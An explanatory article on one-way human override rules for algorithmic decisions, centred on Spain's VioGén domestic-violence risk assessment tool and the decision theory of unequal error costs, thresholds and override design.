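# One-directional override rules: letting people correct AI decisions only toward the safer side

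## What is a one-directional override rule?

A one-directional override rule, or one-way rule, allows people to change an algorithm's decision in one direction but not the other. An override here is any change a person makes to an algorithm's decision or score. People who write such rules usually think that one kind of mistake is much worse than another, for example that leaving someone in danger is worse than protecting someone who did not need it. The rules therefore allow overrides that reduce the risk of the worse mistake and forbid those that increase it. The drawback is that people who notice that a decision is needlessly cautious cannot correct it, and the case for a one-way rule depends largely on how much those lost corrections would have been worth.

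Similar rules exist in several fields. Spain's police have worked under one since at least 2016 when using VioGén, a program that the Interior Ministry launched in July 2007. VioGén estimates the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will attack her again. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the ministry's security department, counted more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women by January 2025.

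### How VioGén sets a level of protection

When police learn of a case of partner violence, an officer, never the victim, fills in a standard form. The officer draws on the victim's statement and, where possible, on witnesses, the suspect, documents and what colleagues saw at the scene. The version introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators, which the officer marked as present or not present. They include the use of weapons, death threats, extreme jealousy, and whether the woman has said she wants to end the relationship. The program gives each indicator a weight, adds up the weights of those that are present and converts the total into a risk level. It does not learn from new cases, and the cut-offs its designers set do not change.

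Each level carries a list of police measures that officers must apply at once, and they may add others. Women at the higher levels have received regular patrols near their homes, access to a shelter and police monitoring of the man's movements, according to *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York Times report published in The Star. The level also sets how soon police must reassess the case: within 72 hours at the extreme level, seven days at high, 30 days at medium, and 60 or 90 days at low, depending on whether a court order is in force.

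The override rule applies after the program scores a case and before protection is assigned. Section 3.8 of Instruction 1/2025 provides that the program's result "podrá ser modificado al alza" (may be modified upward). The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad issued the instruction in January 2025, and it took effect on 30 June 2025. The officer must first complete the assessment and see the automatic level. The officer may then raise it if there are signs of danger that the form's indicators do not capture and the officer thinks the change is necessary to protect the victim better. Officers can also do this at every follow-up assessment. No clause lets officers lower a level, although the level can still fall if a later form produces a lower score.

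The same instruction removed the lowest of the scale's five levels, "no apreciado" (risk not appreciated), leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad explained that the label was a poor fit because some of the women given it later suffered assaults, a few of them serious. The change also raised the minimum level of police attention. Under the earlier protocol, a woman rated "not appreciated" who had no court order had no set date for another assessment. At the low level, she is now due for one within ninety days.

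### Where the cut-offs came from

The program's result already errs on the side of protection before any officer sees it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, describes how the developers set the cut-offs for the fourth version of the form, which police began to use in 2016. They followed 3,907 cases from autumn 2015 until the end of April 2016 to see which women reported new violence. They used 60% of the cases to build the model and 40% to test it. Total scores ran from 0 to about 68, and the cut-offs between the five levels were roughly 9, 22, 35 and 45 points.

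Three criteria guided the choice of cut-offs. The lowest cut-off had to leave few women wrongly in the bottom level, even if this caused many false alarms. Most of the grave cases had to come out above medium. The number of women at each level also had to be in proportion to the resources police had for protecting them. This last criterion works against the other two. It makes a woman's level depend on how many patrols there are as well as how dangerous her situation is, and an officer who raises a level draws on the same limited supply of patrols. According to figures collected by Eticas, 87% of about 69,500 active cases in 2021 were at "not appreciated" or low, 12% at medium, and fewer than 1% at high or extreme.

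Officers can change the automatic level but seldom do. Eticas cite a 2014 doctoral thesis by Zurita Bayona, which found that officers left it unchanged in 95% of cases. That figure predates three revisions of the protocol, but a New York Times investigation published in 2024 found about the same share. Eticas conclude that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and defer to it over their own judgment. This is plausible, though officers would also agree often if the score were usually right. An upward-only rule makes the figure even harder to interpret, because officers who think a level is too high have no way to record their disagreement, and the statistics count it as acceptance.

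### Two errors, and how to measure them

A system that decides whom to protect can make two kinds of error. It can give little protection to a woman whose partner then attacks her, which is called a false negative or a miss. This is the dangerous error that VioGén's rule is meant to prevent. The system can also give heavy protection to a woman who would have come to no harm without it, which is called a false positive or a false alarm. False positives also harm people, though less visibly. Police watch a man who was no threat, the woman lives with patrols and restrictions, and the officers are not available to protect someone else.

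The safer side is the decision that a rule's designers judge less harmful if it turns out to be wrong. In VioGén that is the higher risk level, though assigning it can still have drawbacks. A protective override moves a decision toward the safer side, as when an officer raises a case from low to medium, and a relaxing override moves it away, as when an officer lowers a case from medium to low.

Three quantities describe how often each error occurs. Applying them to a scale with several levels requires a cutoff, so we count medium or above as an alarm.

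- The *base rate* is the share of all assessed women who would suffer another attack.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of those women for whom the program raises an alarm. Every dangerous error lowers it.
- *Specificity* is the share of the remaining women, those who would not suffer another attack, for whom the program raises no alarm. Every opposite error lowers it.

Lowering the threshold to "low" would raise sensitivity and reduce specificity, and raising it would do the reverse. Nobody can measure either accurately in VioGén, because protection may prevent the attack that would have shown that an alarm was correct.

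Killings are so rare among women who report violence that even an accurate test for them would raise mostly false alarms. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, put the probability that a woman would be killed after reporting violence at about one in ten thousand, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). At that rate, ten of every 100,000 women who report violence would be killed. A test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, better than anything available, would flag nine of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the other 99,990 women, about 1,100 false alarms for every correct one. Further assaults are far more common than killings, which is one reason why VioGén's main score predicts assaults.

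Even for assaults, the score is only moderately accurate. AlgorithmWatch reported that López Ossorio's team had found an area under the curve between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman who was attacked again than to a randomly chosen woman who was not. A coin toss would give 0.5. At this level of accuracy, no cut-off can avoid missing women who will be attacked again without flagging a great many women as at risk.

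Misses have driven most of the public criticism. A leaked document from Spain's judicial council showed that, of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attackers, 14 had a low or non-specific rating. In 2015 about 94% of all active cases were rated at the two lowest levels, so 14 out of 15 is close to what one would expect if the rating were unrelated to homicide. Fifteen deaths are too few to establish that it is unrelated, and protection at the higher levels may have saved some women. In 2019 the developers added a separate scale for lethal violence, but misses continued. Morondo Taramundi (2025), in *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio*, describes a series of killings in December 2022 and January 2023 in which half of the women killed were already known to the authorities, and many had a rating of medium or low.

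### A killing after the lowest rating

One of these errors reached the Audiencia Nacional, the national court that hears claims against Spain's ministries. On 17 September 2016 a woman took a medical report of an assault to a post of the Guardia Civil, a national police force, and asked for a protection order against her husband. The officers recorded her risk as "not appreciated". A judge refused the order the same day, citing the couple's conflicting accounts, the husband's lack of a criminal record and the police rating. Her husband killed her a month later. On 30 September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional held the state liable and awarded her parents and two children a total of 180,000 euros, according to Estévez Mendoza's *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*.

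Accounts differ on what the program had produced. Del Pozo Pérez (2023), in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*, writes that the algorithm gave a level of low and that the officers, without further inquiry, recorded "not appreciated". That would have been a relaxing override, which the rules did not permit. A government answer to the Congreso de los Diputados (2017), Spain's lower house, shows that a new protocol, Instruction 7/2016, had come into force on 17 August 2016 and that its forms had been fully operational since 13 September, four days before the complaint. Magro Servet (2021), a Supreme Court judge, examines the judgment in detail in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* and confirms that this protocol was in force and already allowed officers to change the level only upward.

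If Del Pozo Pérez is right, the officers broke the one-way rule. But neither Magro Servet nor Estévez Mendoza mentions a downgrade. Magro Servet also quotes dissenting members of the Council of State, the government's advisory body, who found no trace of the completed forms in the file. Without the forms, the level the program assigned is hard to establish, so the downgrade is best treated as one author's report.

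The dissenters listed what the officers had failed to pursue or weigh: documented injuries to the woman's face and neck, an earlier complaint about threats with a knife, her statement that her husband had forced her to have sex, and an assault in front of the children. Staff at the municipal equality office had later watched him walk uninvited into her interview and had seen her terror. The dissenters argued that with proper inquiries, the risk level would have been high or extreme. Their list of neglected facts does not depend on hindsight. They also argued that her death alone proved the rating incorrect, but this argument is weaker because a low level means that an attack is unlikely, and some unlikely attacks will happen.

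An upward-only rule could not have prevented this failure. It restricts how officers can change the result, but not the answers they enter in the form. It also allows officers to raise the level but does not require them to. The officers in this case could have raised it on the day of the complaint and again after the episode at the equality office, but did not do so either time.

### Four possible rules

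VioGén's arrangement is one of four that a designer could choose. Suppose that the program assigns one level and that the officer, judging the same case, would assign another. What happens to the disagreement depends on the rule:

| Rule | Final level | Program: medium; officer: low | Program: low; officer: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | The program's level | Medium | Low |
| Protective overrides only | The higher of the two | Medium | High |
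| Relaxing overrides only | The lower of the two | Low | Low |
| Two-way rule | The officer's level | Low | High |

Instruction 1/2025 calls a tool "actuarial" if professionals may not change the level that the formula produces, and "semi-actuarial" if they may. VioGén's forms are semi-actuarial, but the term does not indicate whether professionals may raise the level, lower it, or do both.

A rule that allows only relaxing overrides arises easily. When an algorithm flags suspicious cases and staff review only those, they can dismiss false alarms but never see the cases it didn't flag. This can be sensible if the designers have set the algorithm to flag cases very freely and rely on staff to weed out the false alarms.

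When an officer can override the program only to give more protection, the final level is never below the program's, regardless of the officer's skill. At any alarm threshold, the officer can only add women to the group above it, so sensitivity cannot fall and specificity cannot rise. A poor officer will cause needless protection but cannot take away protection that the program gave.

A one-directional rule differs from a two-way rule only in cases where the officer would have gone lower than the program. A two-way rule lets the officer's view prevail in those cases, which removes an opposite error if the officer is right and creates a dangerous one if the officer is wrong. All other cases come out the same under both rules, provided that officers judge cases the same way under both. But officers who accept the score 95% of the time may not be forming a separate opinion in most cases. If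 so, any of the three rules that allow overrides would produce nearly the same outcome as allowing none.

A one-way rule may also cover only one step in a longer process. VioGén's applies to the risk level, but the 2025 protocol lets officers reduce protection by closing a case. They may close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another assault are clearly absent. Before doing so, they must have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed the risk after the court's first decision. They may also close a low- or medium-risk case if no court measures are in force and the woman has freely and repeatedly declined protection. An officer who cannot change "medium" to "low" on a hunch can therefore still end police supervision, but under stricter conditions and with a duty to leave a record.

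### Vetoes and warnings

A one-way rule is different from a human veto, though people sometimes describe it as one. A veto stops a proposed action and leaves things as they were, so whether it protects anyone depends on what the algorithm proposes. If VioGén could only propose ending protection, an officer's veto would keep women protected and would amount to a protective override. The same veto would be a relaxing override if VioGén could only propose starting protection. A one-way rule allows corrections only toward the safer side, whatever the algorithm proposes. Spanish officers do not have a veto over VioGén, since they cannot reject a level and leave the woman with none, but they can replace it with a different level, which a veto would not allow. As Estévez Mendoza describes the procedure, the program asks officers whether they agree with the result, and those who disagree must reject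 it and choose the level that seems right, provided that it is higher.

A warning is weaker than either, because the person who receives it may ignore it. When VioGén's indicators suggest that a case could turn lethal, the program attaches a notice to the police report to alert the judge and recommend further expert assessment. The judge does not have to order that assessment. Magro Servet notes that no provision makes the police level binding on a judge deciding on a protection order, either.

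The police had to treat the September 2016 rating as a minimum, which they could exceed but not go below, while for the judge it was advice to weigh with the injuries and the testimony. Formally, a judge who distrusts a VioGén level may depart from it in either direction. Del Pozo Pérez argues that the judge in this case nevertheless relied on the rating almost entirely, and she wants courts to treat the police level as one indication among several.

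## How do unequal error costs set the point at which to act?

A rule like VioGén's rests on the judgment that a missed attack is far worse than needless protection. Decision theory can turn that judgment into a break-even probability of harm, above which protecting a woman is better, on average, than not protecting her. This probability determines when to act. Whether officers should be free to correct the result in both directions is a separate question.

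### Deriving the break-even probability

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, weights the cost of each decision under each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then picks the decision with the lowest total. This decision may not match the more likely outcome. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because paying out on a fraud would cost it much more than annoying a customer.

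Suppose that a woman will be attacked with probability p unless police protect her, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Protecting her is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(opposite), where C(opposite) is the cost of needless protection. Not protecting her has an expected cost of p × C(dangerous). The two are equal when

p = C(opposite) / (C(opposite) + C(dangerous))

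Above this probability, protection has the lower expected cost. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the dangerous error is r times as costly as the opposite error, the break-even probability is 1 / (1 + r). The table applies this to three ratios and to a woman whose risk is 10%. Its unit is the cost of one needless protection.

| Cost ratio, dangerous to opposite | Break-even probability | Expected cost of protecting at 10% risk | Expected cost of not protecting at 10% risk |
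|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 to 1 | 16.7% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 1 | 33.3% | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Only someone who accepts the first ratio should protect her. That person is also willing to protect 21 women at the break-even risk when only one of them would be attacked. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same formula and adds that when costs differ from case to case, each case has its own threshold.

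Legal scholars reason about the standard of proof in the same way. Koppl (2018) describes a rule under which a court convicts only if the probability of guilt is high enough to outweigh the harm of a wrongful conviction. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is ten in eleven, or about 91%.

The costs are easy to misstate. Elkan gives the example of a German credit dataset whose published cost table assigns 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing one who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money whatever the applicant would have done, so the two entries for refusal should be equal, not 1 and 0. The error does not change the threshold here, because the threshold depends only on how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for each type of applicant. It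 does distort the totals. Elkan compares two groups of four customers whose results for the bank differ by 8, but the table gives a difference of 6.

Counting the whole harm of an attack as the cost of a dangerous error can similarly set the threshold for police protection too low. The cost is only the harm that protection would have prevented, which may be less. Suppose an attack is 20 times as costly as protection, and protection costs the same whether or not the woman needs it. The break-even probability of an attack is then 5% if protection always works, and 10% if it prevents only half of attacks.

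### Calibration

A threshold of 4.8% makes sense only if the program's probabilities are calibrated. In a calibrated model, one in ten of the cases given a 10% probability turn out to be harmful, and likewise for every other value. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that with such a model, the break-even probability is the threshold that minimizes the total cost of errors. A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If a tenth of women who report violence suffer another attack, a program that gives every one of them a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to protect.

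Poor calibration changes the cost ratio without anyone intending it. If a program reports double the true risk and police act on figures above 4.8%, they are acting on true risks above 2.4%, which would be right for a cost ratio of about 41 to 1. Designers can correct the probabilities against observed outcomes. They can also test many cut-offs on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total error cost. Elkan recommends this second method for models that rank cases well but give probabilities that are too extreme.

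Changing the threshold can save a lot of money without changing the model. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tests this on a calibrated model that predicts which customers will leave a telephone company. On 1,409 customers, lowering the threshold from 50% to 4% cut the total cost of errors from $311,496 to $59,300, without any human overrides. The model flagged 99% of the customers who left, up from 51%, but the share of flagged customers who actually left fell from 65% to 35%.

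VioGén's cut-offs are points on a scale, so nobody can read a cost ratio directly from them. To infer one, researchers would need the rate of new attacks among women just above and below a cut-off, but protection changes that rate.

### Where the costs can enter

Designers can account for unequal error costs when they train a model, when they set the threshold that turns its output into a decision, or when they write the rule for overriding that decision. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) lists several training and threshold methods and contrasts them with methods that cap the rate of the dangerous error.

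Designers build the costs into training by giving more weight to the cases they most want to catch or by removing some of the others. Elkan calculated that, to make a model that acts at a 50% probability behave as if it acted at 4.8%, they should cut the number of harmless cases to a twentieth. But he advised against this for the standard methods he examined, because changing the mix of cases had little effect on what those methods learned. He recommended training on the original data and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities.

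Weighting the training data also inflates the probabilities. With a weight of 20, an ideal model outputs 50% when the true risk is 4.8%. If someone applies the 4.8% threshold to these outputs, the system acts at a true risk of about 0.25%, as if the dangerous error were 400 times as bad as the other error.

Medical researchers have seen this inflation when rebalancing data in which deaths are rare. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with simulations. In *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a study at one Vietnamese centre, every model overestimated the risk of death after strong rebalancing. Recalibration helped, although the test set contained only 13 deaths.

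### Training on unequal costs can backfire

Many engineers assume that a model will serve people's priorities best if its training takes those priorities into account. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) develops a version of this idea, using training losses that reflect the decision a prediction will inform. In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), Autor, Caplin and colleagues tested the assumption by using a deep neural network to diagnose disease from 91,324 chest X-rays and a transformer to recognise objects in CIFAR, a standard collection of small images.

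Each test gave one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of any other. Some models trained with these weights. Others trained without them, and a formula then adjusted their predictions to apply the same 99-to-1 priority. Each version was run five times and scored by the weighted loss, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities in which the chosen class counts 99 times as much. The weighted models had been trained to minimize this same loss.

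| Class given more weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Improvement in final classifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | none |
| Infiltration (hazy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | none |
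| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Neutral training followed by adjustment gave a lower average loss than weighted training for every class. In every class except infiltration, even its worst run beat the best weighted run. The gains in final classifications were smaller and less consistent, as one would expect, since a better probability changes a decision only if the improvement moves it across a threshold.

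Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating the task of learning how likely each class is from the task of choosing an answer given those probabilities. Heavy weights give the right incentive for choosing but weaken the incentive to learn. In a simple choice between pneumonia and no pneumonia, the best unweighted predictions for two patients with true risks of 10% and 50% are 10% and 50%. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia cases, they become about 92% and 99%. A model that learns to tell these patients apart then barely changes its output, so training rewards it little for doing so.

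These results favour putting the error costs into the threshold, but the advantage may be modest for a system like VioGén. The tests involved many classes, whereas earlier work by three of the four researchers found only small effects when a model classified patients simply as having pneumonia or not. Autor and colleagues also found that weighted training did clearly better than neutral training with no adjustment afterwards, which was the worst of the three options.

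Bryan and Gans (2026) also qualify the case for neutral training. In *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, they argue that the best way to train a model depends on how people will combine its predictions with their own checks, and maximising accuracy alone is generally not optimal. By the same reasoning, a designer who knows that officers can only add protection might set the automatic cut-off somewhat above the break-even probability and rely on officers to find the cases it misses.

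### Counting the same asymmetry twice

Unequal costs move the threshold, but they do not by themselves show that people should be allowed to override only toward protection. Suppose a ministry treats wrongly denying protection as 20 times as costly as giving it unnecessarily, and so sets its cut-off at 4.8%. The program estimates a woman's risk at 6% and assigns protection. An officer then learns that the man who threatens her has begun a long prison sentence in another country, and reasonably lowers the estimate to 1%. By the ministry's figures, the expected cost is 0.99 if the protection stays and 0.20 if it is removed.

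With a cost ratio of 20 to 1, the officer's estimate of the chance of an attack had to fall below 4.8% to justify relaxing the decision, compared with 50% if the costs were equal. A one-way rule forbids this override however low the estimate falls. If the ministry's only reason for the ban is that missed attacks are 20 times as costly, it has used that reason twice, first to set the cut-off and then to restrict the officer.

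Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, raised a closely related objection to how US agencies assessed cancer risks. At each step, such as estimating emissions, exposure or the effect of a dose, analysts chose assumptions that made the risk look high. These margins multiply. If a risk is the product of five factors and analysts double each one, the result is 32 times too high. The officials who received the estimate could then add their own caution, often without knowing how much the estimate already contained.

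Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted analysts to report the expected risk and let policymakers decide how much weight to give preventing it. If people dread cancer more than other causes of death, they argued, governments should value preventing a cancer death more highly, without exaggerating how likely it is. They also showed that uneven caution can increase harm. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will appear 2.5 times as dangerous as A, and regulators may restrict the wrong one. Police with a fixed number of patrols face the same problem if some officers raise risk levels much more readily than others.

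The objection is weaker where the cut-off does not fully reflect the costs. For example, limited police resources may have pushed VioGén's cut-offs above the break-even point. Protective overrides could then partly correct for this. Lowering the cut-offs would do so more evenly, because a woman's protection would depend less on which officer handled her case. Either change would require more patrols.

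A ministry may also have reasons for a one-way rule that do not depend on the cost ratio alone. Whether to accept an override also depends on how often it is right, and officers may be much worse at spotting false alarms than at spotting missed danger. Similarly, courts in the United States require strong proof to convict because of the serious harm of convicting an innocent person. Prosecutors also generally cannot appeal an acquittal, but the usual defence of that rule is that the state should not try a person twice for the same crime.

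### When the cost ratio is unknown or disputed

Few institutions publish a cost ratio, and people disagree about what it should be, partly because they disagree about whose losses count. Flores and colleagues distinguish two situations. In sentencing, people hold different opinions about how a year of wrongful imprisonment compares with letting a shoplifter go free. In prostate cancer screening, patients differ in how they weigh avoiding a slow cancer against avoiding impotence or incontinence, so the right threshold itself varies from patient to patient.

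A range of ratios gives a range of thresholds. If everyone involved puts the ratio somewhere between 5 to 1 and 20 to 1, they should all agree to protect a woman whose risk is above 16.7% and not to protect one whose risk is below 4.8%. Their disagreement affects only the cases in between. An agency can count these cases first, and if there are few, it may not need to settle the ratio precisely.

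An agency that averages over possible cost ratios has to say which cost it is unsure about, because this changes the threshold. Suppose a missed attack seems equally likely to be 20 times or 5 times as costly as needless protection. If the agency is unsure only about the cost of a missed attack, it should use the average ratio of 12.5 to 1, which gives a threshold of 7.4%. If it is unsure only about the cost of needless protection, the same two ratios give a threshold of 11.1%.

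Flores and colleagues recommend judging models over a range of thresholds when the costs are uncertain. The Brier score does this. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and it equals the average cost of a model's errors when every relative cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Where people can agree on limits to the range of thresholds, Flores and colleagues suggest averaging only within those limits. Simple accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally costly, yet it was the most common measure at two of the three 2024 machine-learning conferences they surveyed.

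In such a dispute, a one-way rule lets only the more cautious side replace the ministry's values with a personal judgment. Suppose the official ratio is 10 to 1, with a threshold of 9.1%, and two officers accept the program's estimates but not the ratio. An officer who favors 20 to 1 can raise the level of a woman at 7%, but an officer who favors 5 to 1 cannot lower the level of a woman at 12%. Spain's 2025 instruction partly guards against this by tying upgrades to signs of danger that the form does not capture. An officer who follows it needs new information about the case, not just a stronger aversion to missed attacks.

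## When does a one-way human check reduce total cost?

An override matters only when the officer and the program disagree. To decide whether it should stand, a ministry has to compare how often an attack would follow in such cases with the break-even probability set by the error costs. It has to do this separately for protective and relaxing overrides, because the officer can be more or less worried than the program.

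### The two-condition test

Suppose that the program and the officer each rate a case as safe or unsafe, and that police protect every woman whose final rating is unsafe. If a missed attack is r times as costly as needless protection, the break-even probability is 1 / (1 + r). Accepting the officer's protective overrides reduces total cost when the average risk among the women whom only the officer rates unsafe is higher than that:

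P(attack | program safe, officer unsafe) > 1 / (1 + r)

For relaxing overrides the inequality is reversed, because accepting them saves needless protection but exposes the women who were in danger. They reduce total cost when

P(attack | program unsafe, officer safe) < 1 / (1 + r)

Together, the two comparisons determine which of the four override rules is cheapest:

| Risk when only the officer rates the case unsafe | Risk when only the program rates the case unsafe | Cheapest rule |
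|---|---|---|
| Above break-even | Above break-even | Protective overrides only |
| Below break-even | Below break-even | Relaxing overrides only |
| Above break-even | Below break-even | Two-way rule |
| Below break-even | Above break-even | No override |

A protective-only rule is therefore cheapest when a single "unsafe" rating, from either the officer or the program, is enough to justify protection.

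### An example with 10,000 cases

In this invented example, 10,000 women have reported violence, and 1,000 of them would be attacked again without protection. The program has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, while the officer has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. Their errors are independent, so the officer is no more likely to miss a woman in danger if the program has missed her too.

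| Ratings | Would suffer an attack | Would not | Risk of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 560 | 180 | 75.7% |
| Program unsafe, officer safe | 240 | 720 | 25.0% |
| Program safe, officer unsafe | 140 | 1,620 | 8.0% |
| Both safe | 60 | 6,480 | 0.9% |

At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, the break-even probability is 4.8%. The women whom only the officer rates unsafe have a risk of 8.0%, so protecting them is worthwhile even though 92% of them do not need it. The women whom only the program rates unsafe have a risk of 25%, so the officer should not be able to remove their protection. The protective-only rule therefore has the lowest total cost. The next table gives the total for each rule, again in units of one needless protection.

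| Rule | Missed attacks | Needless protections | Cost at 20 to 1 | Cost at 5 to 1 | Cost at 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 200 | 900 | 4,900 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| Protective overrides only | 60 | 2,520 | 3,720 | 2,820 | 2,640 |
| Relaxing overrides only | 440 | 180 | 8,980 | 2,380 | 1,060 |
| Two-way rule | 300 | 1,800 | 7,800 | 3,300 | 2,400 |

The best rule depends on the cost ratio. At 5 to 1, the break-even probability is 16.7%, which lies between 8.0% and 25%, so neither type of override reduces total cost and the program should decide alone. At 2 to 1, it is 33.3%, and only relaxing overrides reduce total cost. The best rule switches at 3 to 1 and again at 11.6 to 1. Two ministries with the same program and equally skilled officers could therefore need opposite rules.

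In this example, the two-way rule does not have the lowest total cost at any cost ratio. It could only if the women whom only the officer rates unsafe were more likely to be in danger than the women whom only the program rates unsafe, and here they are less likely. When errors are independent, this comparison depends on which of the two is the better judge overall, as measured by the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds of an "unsafe" rating for a woman in danger divided by the same odds for a woman who is not. It is 36 for the program and 9.3 for the officer.

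The result changes if the officer is much better, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% each. The risk is then 31.9% when only the officer rates a case unsafe and 4.5% when only the program does. Because 4.5% is just under the break-even probability of 4.8%, the two-way rule costs less at 20 to 1 (1,450, against 1,505 for the protective-only rule). Above 21.4 to 1, the protective-only rule costs less again.

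These margins matter to a ministry that does not know how good its officers are. At 20 to 1, banning relaxing overrides costs 55 units if the officers are excellent, but allowing them costs 4,080 if the officers are as weak as in the first example. This is a good argument for a one-way rule when the dangerous error is very costly. The argument is weaker at 5 to 1, where the ban costs 655 units if the officers are excellent.

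The best rule depends on the base rate as well as the officers' skill. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 women are in danger, and the program and the original officer are as accurate as before. The risk falls to 0.8% when only the officer rates a case unsafe and to 2.9% when only the program does. Both are below 4.8%, so at a cost ratio of 20 to 1, the relaxing-only rule has the lowest total cost. A protective-only rule that works well for assaults could therefore be a poor choice for a much rarer harm, unless the ministry considers that harm far worse.

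A ministry can also apply the test to particular kinds of override. The 25% risk is an average over all 960 women whom only the program rates unsafe, and some may be in far less danger, such as those whose attacker is in prison abroad. The ministry could allow relaxing overrides on documented grounds like this and forbid the rest.

### Hierarchies, polyarchies and paired medical tests

Economists have studied the same problem in organisations that choose which projects to fund. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of combining the decisions of two fallible reviewers. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either reviewer approves it, while in a hierarchy both must approve. A polyarchy accepts more of the good projects than a hierarchy does, but also more of the bad ones.

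If the project under review is protecting a woman, the protective-only rule is a polyarchy and the relaxing-only rule is a hierarchy. These labels depend on what counts as approval. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a polyarchy based on approvals accepts the same projects as a hierarchy that rejects a project only if both reviewers veto it.

Their version of the test needs only one comparison, because their two reviewers have identical error rates. A project with one approval and one rejection is equally promising whichever reviewer approved it. The organisation should accept such projects if they are profitable on average, as a polyarchy does, and reject them if they lose money, as a hierarchy does.

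When two reviewers are equally accurate and err independently, one of the two one-way rules is always at least as good as the other options. If both are as accurate as the program, the risk in a disputed case is 16.5%. The protective-only rule then has the lowest total cost when a missed danger counts more than about 5.1 times as much as a false alarm, and the relaxing-only rule does below that ratio. Giving one reviewer the final decision makes sense only if that reviewer is more accurate.

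Doctors face the same choice when they combine two tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule called "believe the positive", which counts a patient as ill if either test is positive. This corresponds to the protective-only rule. The opposite rule, "believe the negative", counts a patient as ill only if both tests are positive and corresponds to the relaxing-only rule.

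*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives limits, derived by the medical statistician Margaret Pepe, on how much harm each rule can do. Under "believe the positive", the false-positive rate cannot exceed the sum of the two tests' rates. In the example, that limit is 10% plus 20%, or 30%, and the actual rate is 28%. A ministry that knows both false-positive rates can therefore calculate the maximum rate of needless protection before adopting the rule.

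*Assessing the gain in diagnostic performance when combining two diagnostic tests* (Macaskill, Walter and colleagues, 2002) recommends weighing the additional true positives against the additional false positives when neither option is clearly better. In the example, protective overrides catch 140 more women in danger and protect 1,620 others needlessly, or 11.6 needless protections for each attack caught. The rule therefore reduces total cost only if a missed attack is counted as more than 11.6 times as bad as a needless protection.

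### Lowering the program's cut-off instead

The example so far compares the officer's help with leaving the program as it is. But the ministry could also lower the program's cut-off so that it rates more cases as unsafe, which in this example removes almost all the advantage of the one-way rule.

To calculate its effect, we need to know how the program's scores are spread. Suppose the scores of women in danger and of other women follow two normal distributions with the same variance. The best cut-off for a ratio of 20 to 1 then gives a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 75.3%. With this cut-off, the program misses 75 attacks and protects 2,219 women needlessly, for a total cost of about 3,724, compared with 3,720 for the original program with protective overrides.

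The officer seemed so useful because the original cut-off was wrong for these costs. A sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would be the best choice if the cost ratio were about 5.6 to 1, but here it is 20 to 1. The protective overrides mostly made up for the program rating too few women unsafe. Once the ministry corrects the cut-off, the women whom only the officer rates unsafe have a risk of 3.7%, which is below break-even. Allowing protective overrides would then raise the cost from 3,724 to about 4,030.

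The result depends on how the scores are distributed. If the standard deviation among women in danger is 25% larger than among the others, and the original error rates are the same, retuning has a total cost of about 4,090 and the protective-only rule is better. If it is 20% smaller, retuning has a total cost of about 3,340 and is clearly better than the rule. Hanley (1996) reports that two investigators found no cases in which assuming normal distributions would seriously mislead an analysis of rating data. This supports the assumption about general shape, but it does not show that the variances are equal. A ministry with past data can use it to test other cut-offs.

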